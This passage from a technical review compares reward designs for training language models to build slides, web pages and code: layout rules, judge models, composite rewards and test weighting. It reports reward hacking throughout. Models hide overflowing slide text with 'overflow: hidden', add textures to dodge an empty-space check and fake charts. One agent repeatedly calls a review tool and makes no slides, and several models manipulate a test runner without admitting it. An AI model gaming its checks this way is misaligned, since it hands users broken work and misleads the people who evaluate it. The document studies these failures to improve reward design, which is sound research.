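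The team repeated the training with other judges. Training with Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ratings, gave an average of 72.4 on games and 59.0% on websites. Training with the weaker Qwen3.6-27B, whose correlation was 0.613, gave almost no overall gain. Function rose to 62.4 but appearance fell to 75.4, so function again improved at the expense of appearance, apparently with the penalty still in place. The penalty depends on the judge detecting that a game looks worse, so it offers little protection if the judge does this poorly.

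### Better evidence or a separate penalty

The two projects fixed different failures. In the Qwen experiment, the judge gave credit for claims in the code that it could not test, and the recording supplied the missing evidence. A length limit would have shortened the pages without making their buttons work.

*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) offers more evidence for this first remedy. Its grader works out what a user should be able to do on a requested site, tries it in a browser, and gives a pass only after observing the expected change. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this grader passed 52.0% of the checks on WebGen-Bench, 7.9 percentage points more than when it was trained with a matched reward based on appearance and scripted tests.

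In WebCatalyst, the judge already had evidence from playing the games, but appearance scores still fell by ten points. Better evidence about function could not have prevented this, because the reward neglected appearance.

WebCatalyst also shows that longer code need not be a sign of exploitation. The model's pages grew from 33 to 39 kilobytes on average, but the share of code in functions that directly carried out successful actions also grew, from 10.6% to 13.2%, so at least some of the added code was useful. Action-Trace Credit encourages such code, so the measure is not fully independent of the training method. Still, the same measurement on the Qwen team's longer pages would help show how much of their extra CSS and JavaScript was padding.

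Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, found the same trade-off between function and appearance when they used a weighted sum as the reward. The sum combined a screenshot score, the share of browser interactions that succeeded, and a small bonus for features of the code. Training on interactions alone produced pages that worked but looked simple, while training on screenshots alone produced attractive pages that worked less well. As they moved weight from screenshots to interactions, the share of pages on which every attempted interaction succeeded rose from about 28% to 37%. The visual score was highest when screenshots had the most weight.

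The two goals conflicted only to a degree. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training with the screenshot reward alone raised the score on functional tests from 26.1% to 38.8%, partly because more pages built successfully. The full reward raised it to 41.8%. Tsai and colleagues settled on weights of 0.6 for screenshots, 0.3 for interactions and 0.1 for code.

Under WebCatalyst's penalty, as in a weighted sum, enough extra function can still offset a loss of appearance, but it takes much more function to do so. The penalty applies only to games that look worse than their reference, so once a game looks good enough, the model can gain more by improving how the game plays. However, the system compares only the best screenshot from each game, so an ugly second level might not be penalized.

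## Slides scored by layout rules or by a judge model

In the website and game projects, a judge model scored taste as part of the reward, and its scores had to stay reliable while another model was trained to maximize them. Slides are a good test of whether a judge is needed. People care a lot about how a slide looks, but a program can detect many of the things that make one look bad, such as text running off the bottom or a picture covering a heading, by measuring size and position.

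### What a program can measure on a slide

Many systems write each slide as an HTML page, usually meant to be 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, a 16:9 ratio. Once a browser has laid out the page, a program can read its height and the bounding box of every element (the smallest rectangle that contains it). It can also take a screenshot and examine the pixels. It can then check whether the slide has the right proportions, how much of it is empty, whether elements overlap, and whether the content sits mostly on one side.

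The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a slide reward with three levels. The lowest applies rules about position, spacing, colour and typography to the HTML, and also checks for invented or repeated images. The middle level measures the elements after the browser has rendered them. The top level checks the image of the rendered slide for problems such as abnormal empty areas.

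During training, the model learned to satisfy the measurements by cutting off content that was too long and manipulating spacing. The team repaired the renderer so that these tricks no longer worked, and the share of pages with exact 16:9 proportions rose from 40% to 92%. Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar repair when their model shrank the canvas of its drawings to one pixel.

People preferred GLM-5's slides to those of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, 67.5% of the time overall, 65% for visual appeal, 60% for content and 57.5% for layout. These figures compare whole models, so they are weak evidence of the reward's effect. GLM-5 has about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, and its slide training also included keeping the best of several attempts and masking out defective pages. Layout, which the rules measure most directly, had the lowest win rate. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so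 they could come from as few as 40 comparisons, in which case the layout result could easily be chance.

### Four rules for one slide

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the reward much better, using GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller Zhipu model with 30 billion parameters. The model writes the next slide in one go from the user's request, the research and plan for the presentation, and all earlier slides.

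To decide what to measure, the team had six people with experience in slide design mark 21 kinds of flaw on about 2,000 generated slides. Layout flaws were the best predictor of which of two slides a person preferred. The team picked four layout flaws and wrote a rule for each.

| Flaw | How the program measures it |
|---|---|
| Wrong proportions | Opens the page in a window 10 pixels high, reads the height of the content, and compares width to height |
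| Empty space | Turns the screenshot grey and marks the places where brightness hardly varies within a box of about 200 by 150 pixels |
| Overlap | Finds elements that cover each other, stick out of their container or leave the slide |
| Imbalance | Finds the average position of the visible elements and its distance from the centre |

The second rule uses a large box so that the gaps between lines of text do not count as empty. The overlap rule exempts elements such as watermarks and corner badges, unless they cover the main content. In the last rule, a sideways shift of 5% of the slide's width counts as much as a vertical shift of 15% of its height, because people notice sideways imbalance more.

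Each measurement becomes a reward between 0 and 1. For the proportions, if x is width divided by height, the reward is

$$R = \exp\!\left(-16\,u^2 - 64\,\max(-u-0.04,\;0)^2\right),\qquad u=\ln\frac{x}{16/9}$$

The second term applies only to slides more than about 4% too tall, which is the more common error. A slide 800 pixels high instead of 720 scores 0.64, and one 900 pixels high scores 0.05. A slide 72 pixels too short still scores 0.84.

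The rules for proportions and empty space penalize opposite faults. A model can make an overlong slide fit by deleting text, but if it deletes too much, the slide looks empty and loses reward under the empty-space rule. Neither rule measures whether the deleted text mattered.

The team then checked the rules and several judge models against the human labels. The table gives the chance that each method rates a randomly chosen flawed slide worse than a sound one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

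| Flaw | Rule | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proportions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Empty space | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Overlap | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Imbalance | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.2 accepted the proportions of almost every slide, including some that were nearly square, although its instructions stated the criterion. The rules were also cheaper, since they need only ordinary processors, while scoring 50,000 slides with GPT-5.2 would have cost about $200. The comparison may slightly overstate the rules' lead, because the team refined the overlap and balance rules repeatedly and may have used these same labels to do so.

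### Hidden text and textured backgrounds

The model found ways around two of the rules. It met the 16:9 target with style properties such as `overflow: hidden`, which tells the browser not to show whatever doesn't fit:

```css
.slide { height: 720px; overflow: hidden; }
```

Suppose a slide on baking sourdough needs 900 pixels of height, which would earn it 0.05 for its proportions. This line makes the browser cut off the bottom 180 pixels, so the slide measures exactly 720 and the reward is 1, but the last steps of the recipe are missing. The model also used `min-height`, which stretches a slide that has too little on it. The team's program now removes such properties before measuring the height, so the content takes up as much room as it needs.

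The model got around the rule about empty space by adding textured backgrounds and background pictures. A faint pattern made the brightness vary, so a bare area no longer registered as empty. The program now removes background pictures and blurs the screenshot slightly before measuring.

Pan and colleagues responded to both exploits by correcting the measurements instead of penalising the tricks. They had found that explicit penalties made the model quickly abandon any error-prone design pattern, and its range of designs collapsed. ReLook's penalty for bad revisions had a similar effect. A corrected measurement removes the benefit of a trick without making ambitious layouts riskier.

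### What people thought of the results

The team trained separate copies of the model with different rewards. Two copies learned from GPT-5-mini's scores, which were based on the slide's HTML for one copy and on an image of the slide for the other. Two others learned from the four rules. For one of these, the program added the four rewards and then computed the advantage as usual. For the other, it computed an advantage for each rule first, so that a rule with widely varying scores could not dominate the others. In every copy trained on the rules, a slide that failed to render got zero.

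People with slide-design experience then scored slides from each copy without knowing which model had made them.

| Reward | Within 5% of 16:9 | GPT-5-mini's score | GPT-5.2's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36% | 4.654 | 3.988 | 3.314 |
| Judge reading the HTML | 64% | 4.638 | 4.018 | 3.308 |
| Judge looking at the slide | 45% | 4.754 | 4.033 | 3.354 |
| Four rules, added | 75% | 4.729 | 4.042 | 3.435 |
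| Four rules, normalised separately | 85% | 4.771 | 4.058 | 3.561 |

The best version of the rules raised the human score by 0.247, about six times the gain from the visual judge. Half of the 0.247 came from the rules themselves and half from how the team combined them. In paired tests, the best version beat every other copy by more than chance would explain. It also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.442), but the difference was borderline.

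GPT-5-mini, the visual judge used in training, ranked the copy trained on its judgements above the copy trained on the sum of the rules, while GPT-5.2 and the human raters ranked the two the other way round. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking. The evidence is thin, because GPT-5-mini's scores for the two copies differ by only 0.025. GPT-5-mini also gave its highest score to the copy trained on separately normalised rules, which had never trained on its judgements. If the judge-trained copy had learned to exploit GPT-5-mini, it should have received the highest score.

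A simpler explanation is that the judge's scores gave the model too little to learn from. In about 30% of the groups, GPT-5-mini gave all eight slides the same score, so the advantages were zero. With the separately normalised rules, this happened in 0.14% of groups. Even the scores from GPT-5.2, a larger judge that was too expensive to use in training, correlated weakly with the human scores on the same slides (a rank correlation of 0.22).

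Weak judgement also hurt DeepPresenter, a system that inspects and revises slides. When it ran with the untrained model and a vision model from the same family, it stopped after one round in about 70% of cases because the vision model detected no problems. Its score from human raters was 3.107, lower than that of the untrained model working alone.

The experiment compares two ways of detecting the same four flaws, so it isn't a general test of rules against taste. The judge's instructions listed the flaws that the rules check and even gave the tolerance for the proportions, which rules can measure more accurately than a judge model can. The human raters also concentrated on layout, so their scores don't show whether training changed how well the slides explained their subject.

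People also used their judgement earlier, when annotators marked flaws and the team chose which ones to measure. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to build a proxy around what currently matters most, but it leaves out whatever is hard to measure. None of the four rules addresses the annotators' most frequent complaint, at 80.8%, which was that pictures were ugly or did not suit the topic.

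### Leaving out one rule at a time

The team repeated the training with each rule removed in turn. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Rule left out | Within 5% of 16:9 | Empty space | Overlap | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 |
| None | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 |
| Proportions | 39% | 0.042 | 0.128 | 0.948 |
| Empty space | 84% | 0.093 | 0.081 | 1.275 |
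| Overlap | 77% | 0.044 | 0.200 | 1.023 |
| Balance | 86% | 0.038 | 0.090 | 2.289 |

When the team stopped rewarding empty space, overlap or balance, that quality ended up worse than before training, by about half or more. Proportions stayed roughly where they started. These results are some of the clearest evidence of crowding out in any of the cases. The likely mechanism is that a model trained to fit everything into 720 pixels, with no reward for keeping elements apart, pushes them on top of each other.

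Some of the rules reinforce each other. Rewarding the use of empty space also improved balance, because filling an empty half of the slide moves the centre of the content toward the middle. Others conflict slightly, and balance was best when the team left out the rule for proportions. People did not score these copies, so the table can't show which rule matters most to them, though the annotators did report that wrong proportions affected their overall impression most.

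### Nearly perfect scores and one template

Several recent projects drop GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Pan and colleagues kept it but also tested the effect of removing it.

The model trained without the penalty scored highest of the study's slide models under the layout rules, with a total reward of 3.89 out of a possible 4, compared with 3.35 with the penalty. The share of slides with the right proportions rose to 95%, empty space nearly vanished, and the imbalance fell from 1.111 to 0.235. But the slides all looked alike, because the model had dropped most of its earlier designs and kept a few conservative ones that never broke a rule. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across possible next tokens, fell from 0.095 before training to 0.072, whereas with the penalty it was 0.099.

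The rules' measurements were accurate here, so this is also crowding out, and the model lost variety. Variety is hard to reward because it is a property of a collection of slides, while the reward is computed on one slide at a time. A judge can miss the loss for the same reason. GPT-5-mini gave the collapsed model 4.72, almost as much as the 4.77 it gave the full method. Human raters might also have missed it if they had seen only a slide or two, and the team did not ask them to score the collapsed model. The claim that the collapse made the model worse rests on the team's own inspection of its output.

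Once all eight attempts use the same safe template, GRPO does little to reverse the collapse. The same was true of the model that wrote one irrelevant theorem for every problem.

The team also considered rewarding variety directly with the Vendi Score, which measures how much the images in a set differ from one another. On this task, the score favoured slides that didn't follow the user's instructions or clashed with the rest of the presentation. A drift penalty is cruder, but it preserves the model's existing abilities, and nobody has to define them first.

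*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, reaches the opposite conclusion about the penalty. The team trained two Qwen3.6 models to write whole presentations, using the same four kinds of rule plus one for readable type. On PresentBench, a benchmark of slide tasks, total scores were equal or higher without the penalty in every comparison. The best model scored 4.36 out of 5 without the penalty and 4.29 with it, up from 4.16 before reinforcement learning. The paper argues that the penalty only restricts the model, because a program can verify the reward and slides that fail to render receive no reward.

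Both of those things were also true of AeSlides, and its scores rose when the penalty was removed. But variety fell, and none of the five rules measures variety, so the higher totals can't settle whether the penalty should be dropped. Results on unfamiliar tasks were also more mixed. On slide tasks from GDPVal, a collection of realistic office work, dropping the penalty helped in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the total fell from 3.62 to 3.37. The score for proportions in that comparison was only 0.58, down from 0.93 before any training, though the earlier imitation stage had already lowered it to 0.70.

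The same paper used two larger models as teachers, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.8-Max. On PresentBench, where a judge model works through detailed checklists about content and design, Qwen-3.8-Max scored 82.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 75.0. The five layout rules reversed that order, giving Qwen-3.8-Max 4.08 and GLM-5.2 4.13. The gap under the rules is small, but they don't reflect Qwen-3.8-Max's lead of nearly eight points on PresentBench, so they measure only one part of a good presentation.

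### An agent that reviewed an empty presentation

A missing drift penalty also contributed to a much cruder failure in *Learning to Present*, by Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to research a topic, plan a presentation and build it with 14 tools. They measured quality as a weighted average of six scores: structure, rendering, content, two judgements of appearance by Claude Opus 4.6, and a test in which a language model tries to guess the original request from the finished slides.

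After each action, the agent's reward was the change in this quality score, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finalizing the presentation successfully earned a bonus of 0.1. One tool, `review_deck`, only reports on the state of the presentation and always succeeds. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called it on all 35 of its turns and made no slides. It collected 35 bonuses of 0.01 and finished with a quality score of zero.

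A typical finished presentation would have earned about three times as much as reviewing did. At step 200, the agent's presentations had an average quality of 0.724, against 0.544 for the untrained model. But making a slide can fail and reviewing cannot, so the model drifted toward reviewing and kept doing it. Training compared only two attempts at a time, which turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. When compared with a failed slide, a harmless review could therefore receive the same advantage as an excellent slide. The average training reward kept rising throughout the collapse.

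The six quality scores did not prevent the exploit, because it used a small bonus outside them. They do make the failure obvious, since an empty presentation scores zero on quality. The gain at step 200 is less certain, because the same scoring system measured it and no people rated the slides.

### Rules for layout and a judge for content

*CogEvol* (2026), from a company of the same name and Tsinghua University, describes models that make teaching material. They write each slide as a structured list of elements with coordinates. Rules about geometry, such as overlaps, overflowing tables and use of the canvas, have a weight of 0.4 in the reward. The other 0.6 is for the score from a vision-language model, which looks at the finished slide and rates how well it covers what the teacher asked for.

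The rules went through five versions, each closing a gap that the model had just exploited. At one point the model began faking charts with styled text, because the chart rules applied only to real charts, and the team added a penalty for that. Rules are no safer from gaming than a judge model, though their gaps are usually easier to find and fix.

A bug in the handling of coordinates weakened the layout rules, which were one half of the composite reward. During that time, the content score rose by 0.46 on a five-point scale, the layout score fell by 0.31, and the share of slides with badly broken layouts reached 45%. After the team repaired the rules, both scores rose together. For the 27-billion-parameter model, training on slides raised content from 89.3 to 92.2 out of 100 and layout from 69.7 to 77.5. These scores come from a judge model, and the team did not have people compare slides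 from before and after this stage.

Variety in the prompts also mattered. When the team tried to clean its training data by taking all the requests from a single source, the eight attempts in each group became so alike that their scores hardly differed. Within 200 steps, the model was worse than before reinforcement learning. Bringing back requests in several styles fixed the problem.

The same team also trained its models to make interactive pages. The judge originally scored screenshots, and the model learned to make games that looked good in the opening frame but did not work. The team added a program that operates the controls and records what changes, and gave zero to pages where nothing responded. It then retrained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on the same data. Game scores had fallen by 12.1 points under the old reward, but rose by 5.8 under the new one.

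For the 27-billion-parameter model, the old screenshot-based scoring measured a drop of 9.7 points on games, while the new program measured a drop of 36 points. That program was also part of the new reward, so tests by people who tried the pages by hand are more independent evidence. They found 6 of 24 pages unusable with the old reward and 3 of 30 with the new one, but the samples were small and the prompts differed between the two rounds.

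## How several signals are combined, and how the combination can fail

In the slide experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the same four rules but changed how they combined them to calculate the advantage. This improved human ratings about as much as introducing the rules had.

### What a weight commits the designer to

In the bakery example, a weighted sum favoured the rich page only if quality had nearly half the weight. If a page that builds earns 1 plus w times its quality, and a page that fails earns nothing, then w must exceed about 0.91.

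It is hard to choose w directly, but each value implies how often the rich page has to build before it is worth more than the plain one, which is easier to judge:

| w | Rich page must build at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% of the time |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 50% |
| Gate: quality only, if it builds | 36% |

With a very large w, the point for building hardly matters, and the sum behaves like the gate in the last row. The right w also changes during training. Once the rich page builds 85% of the time instead of 70%, it scores higher on average at any w above about 0.25.

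A gate needs no weight, but it gives no reward for partial progress. If only 5% of attempts pass every check on the menu and the order form, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and produce no update.

Multiplying two signals is most useful when both give partial credit. A page that scores 0.9 for looks and 0.1 for function gets 0.09, while a page that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.25, although both pairs of scores add up to 1. This discourages the model from sacrificing one quality for the other. But an error in one signal also reduces or inflates the credit for the other, so a faulty check that returns 0 wipes out the credit for a good design.

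A penalty leaves the rest of the reward intact, but the model may avoid anything that could trigger it. ReLook's model avoided revisions, and the slide model avoided error-prone designs.

### A separate advantage for each signal

GRPO normally adds the signals first and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show how this loses information. Suppose a group has two bakery pages, and the reward is one point for a working menu and one for a working order form. GDPO computes an advantage for each check and then adds the advantages:

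| What the two pages pass | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither check; one check | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither check; both checks | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

Under GRPO, a page that passes both checks gets no more credit than a page that passes one, because dividing by the standard deviation of the totals cancels the difference. GDPO normalises the advantages a second time, across the whole training batch, so that adding signals does not make the updates larger.

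Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each signal separately, for a different reason. They proved that in a plain sum, the signal that varies most dominates the advantage. If the signals are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between signal i and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that signal and σ that of the total. With two signals whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

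Their main experiment was on translation, not code. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. With GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English. One English answer received a readability score of 0.99. A judge model that wasn't used in training preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When each score was normalised separately, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time, and the accuracy and readability scores both rose slightly.

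WebGen-R1's reward adds 0.1 for an error-free page to a grade out of 5, and it is vulnerable to the same problem whenever the grades in a group differ.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on code with DeepSeek-R1-7B and 24,000 programming problems. The first reward was the share of tests passed. The second was a point for passing every test with an answer within 4,000 tokens. Some runs added a third reward, a point for code that compiled and ran without crashing. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of problems.

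| Training | Tests passed | Answers over the limit | Crashed or did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed 2.5 percentage points more of the tests. With three, that lead disappeared, but GDPO still did better on length and crashes. Under GDPO, adding the third reward cut crashes by seven percentage points but also lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points, so many programs that would have crashed probably now ran and gave wrong answers. A program that catches every error and prints nothing still earns the reward for not crashing.

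The coding results give one figure per setting. In a separate experiment on tool use, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs and found that GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation was not a substitute for GDPO, because the model trained that way never learned the format.

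Separate normalisation can also lose the differences between attempts whose totals are equal. Suppose two of three attempts pass only the first check and the other passes only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so the group provides no training signal. The *GDPO* paper nevertheless uses this example to support its claim that GDPO preserves differences in groups where every total is equal.

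GDPO can also discard a difference that GRPO would keep. Suppose one page scores 0.9 for looks and passes 5 of 10 checks, while another scores 0.3 for looks and passes 6. The totals are 1.4 and 0.9, so GRPO favors the first page. GDPO uses only the fact that each page scored higher on one signal, so it gives both an advantage of zero. For the same reason, it amplifies a noisy judge whose scores barely differ until that judge counts as much as a reliable test suite.

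### When one signal is much easier than the other

Weights can also fail because one reward is far easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In training curves for a smaller model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped.

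Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The increase was clear only at 0.25. Part of the reason may be that the weight has no effect in some groups under GRPO. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, only their length rewards differ, and dividing by the spread cancels the weight. But GDPO keeps the weight in such groups, and reducing it had just as little effect with that method. Perhaps most problems could be solved in fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy, so even a small length reward was enough to keep answers short.

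A gate worked better. The team paid the length reward only if the answer was also correct, which puts the easy signal behind the hard one. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 68.9% | 0.3% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 68.3% | 10.7% |
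| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 70.3% | 4.9% |

The gate relaxed the length limit under both methods, but accuracy improved only under GDPO. The largest change was on AIME, a hard math contest, where the untrained model scored 55.4%, GRPO with the separate length reward scored 50.2%, and GDPO with the gate scored 57.7%.

The same gate might have helped the vector graphics project whose files kept shrinking. If short files had received a bonus only when the drawing was good enough, a nearly empty file would not have received it.

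### Paying for part of a test suite

Some teams try to avoid the sparse reward of a strict gate by setting the reward to the share of tests a program passes. This makes the signal denser without adding a new one. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing reward in otherwise identical training runs. The experiments used three models and two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

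| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| The same, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning in the first row but led to no reliable gain by the end of training. With 16 attempts, results were about two points worse in every row. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from the share of tests passed to an all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

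The denser reward gave the model more to learn from, since 47% of the attempts in groups with differing rewards had a score strictly between 0 and 1. But when the team applied one small training update using 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, the update hardly raised the probability of a known correct solution on average.

DeepSeek-R1 compared the failed attempts with the correct solution and sorted them into near misses, which needed only a small repair, and fundamentally wrong attempts. Both types appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 36.5% of those 318, the best fundamentally wrong attempt passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, training encouraged at least one fundamentally wrong attempt and discouraged at least one near miss.

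In one example, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it got a higher advantage than a flawed program with a more useful approach. The sorting of attempts depends on one model's judgement and one reference solution, so it may have misclassified some that were close to a different correct solution.

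*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the large number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy enough that Qwen3-8B passed each of them over 80% of the time. If a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, and the score is the fraction passed, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9, while one that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones scores 0.8.

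Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

where ρⱼ is the share of current attempts that pass the test, N(ρⱼ) estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The numerator favours hard tests, and the denominator stops a crowd of similar tests from outvoting a single different one. With the denominator alone, each easy test in the example counts for about 1/9 and the hard test for 1. The first program then scores 1 and the second about 1.8.

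VeRPO adds this to an all-or-nothing reward. The team compared several versions, letting the model attempt each problem up to four times and giving it test results between attempts. The figures are percentages of problems solved on two of the paper's benchmarks.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, ordinary GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Share of tests alone | 29.4 | 29.6 |
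| Reweighted tests alone | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| All-or-nothing, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| The same, plus share of tests | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus reweighted tests | 40.4 | 33.1 |

On Codeforces, the full method gained 8.8 points over ordinary GRPO, but about three of those points seem to come from other changes, such as a preference for solutions that need fewer attempts. Rewarding the plain share of tests passed added only one point to what those changes gained, while rewarding a reweighted share added nearly six. The gains were smaller when the model had only one attempt per problem, averaging 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

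Wang and colleagues also found that, under the strict gate of an all-or-nothing reward, 60–70% of the groups had identical rewards and so produced no update. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that much of the signal recovered from such groups is not useful unless the tests are weighted well.

### Signals that have nothing to do with the shortcut

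Many training setups add a reward for format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags. This makes the reward composite, but it doesn't prevent the model from exploiting a shortcut in the tests. A program that exploits the test runner in a well-formatted answer earns both rewards. Once every attempt in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and has no effect on the advantage.

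Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models with a reward that combined the result of a test runner, which submissions could manipulate, with a score for the format of the reasoning. The models had earlier read documents about the testing environment. In all four, the pass rate reported by the runner rose above the rate under a stricter check that training did not use. The format score did not make the reasoning informative either, as two of the models almost never acknowledged in it that they were manipulating the runner.

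A format term does make sense when format is part of what people want. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice medical questions. A model was supposed to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. It could instead state the answer without reasoning, or write its reasoning outside the tags. The reward was

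$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The first penalty applies when the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the second when too many words come before the reasoning section. The published definition assigns no value to a correct answer in the wrong format, which is the case the model is most likely to exploit. If such an answer is scored as correct, one whose only fault is skipping the reasoning still receives at least 0.5, more than a careful wrong answer.

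The penalties reduced the share of faulty answers on both sets of test questions for Qwen, but on only one for Llama. On 200 questions like those in training, the share of Qwen's answers with either fault fell from 23% without the penalties to 5% with them. On 200 questions from another collection, it fell from 45% to 20%. Llama's share fell from 11% to 6% on the first set, still above the 3% measured before any training. On the second set, it rose from 32% to 36%, and Llama's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

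The same rules imposed the penalties and counted the faults, so a model that rephrased its premature answers would appear to improve. Tarek and Beheshti also report that people preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the untrained model's by more than five to one. But the untrained model had fewer faults by the paper's count, and the reported test statistic is too small for a split that uneven among 150 judgements.

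### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges removes some errors, but only those the judges do not share. If each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five independent judges reduces the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five scores reduces the variance only to 0.6 of its original size, and no number of judges can reduce it below half. If all the judges are too generous to the same kind of page, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

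*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of five reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Some groups used different random initialisations from the start of training, and others only in the final stage. Among the largest models, the summary that a single reward model picked as the best of several beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared their early training and to 90% when they did not.

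The averages could still be exploited. A chat model trained on an averaged reward learned to give about half its answers as lists, a format found in only 8% of the answers that people had compared. A summarising model doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source. Another, trained for factual accuracy, left out numbers. In each case, all five reward models scored the outputs highly because they had been trained on the same data and had learned to associate these features with good answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result consistent with this pattern, that as an ensemble grows, training converges on the policy that maximises the reward models' average score, including any bias they share.

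Newer work finds similar patterns in judges that mark answers against a checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge used in training had credited an item that three stronger judges all rejected. In about 36% of cases, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or had left out, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to the topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions don't show whether the judges erred on the same answers, so they don't directly measure the correlation between their errors. But all five judges considered for training wrongly accepted items more often than they wrongly rejected them, and averaging their scores would preserve that bias.

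Judges of web pages are prone to the first kind of error on an item such as "the form checks the address and shows a confirmation". Three judges that read the bakery's source code might all find the code for the address check and the confirmation message but miss the mismatched label that keeps the message hidden. A program that submits the form would find the fault even if all three judges missed it.

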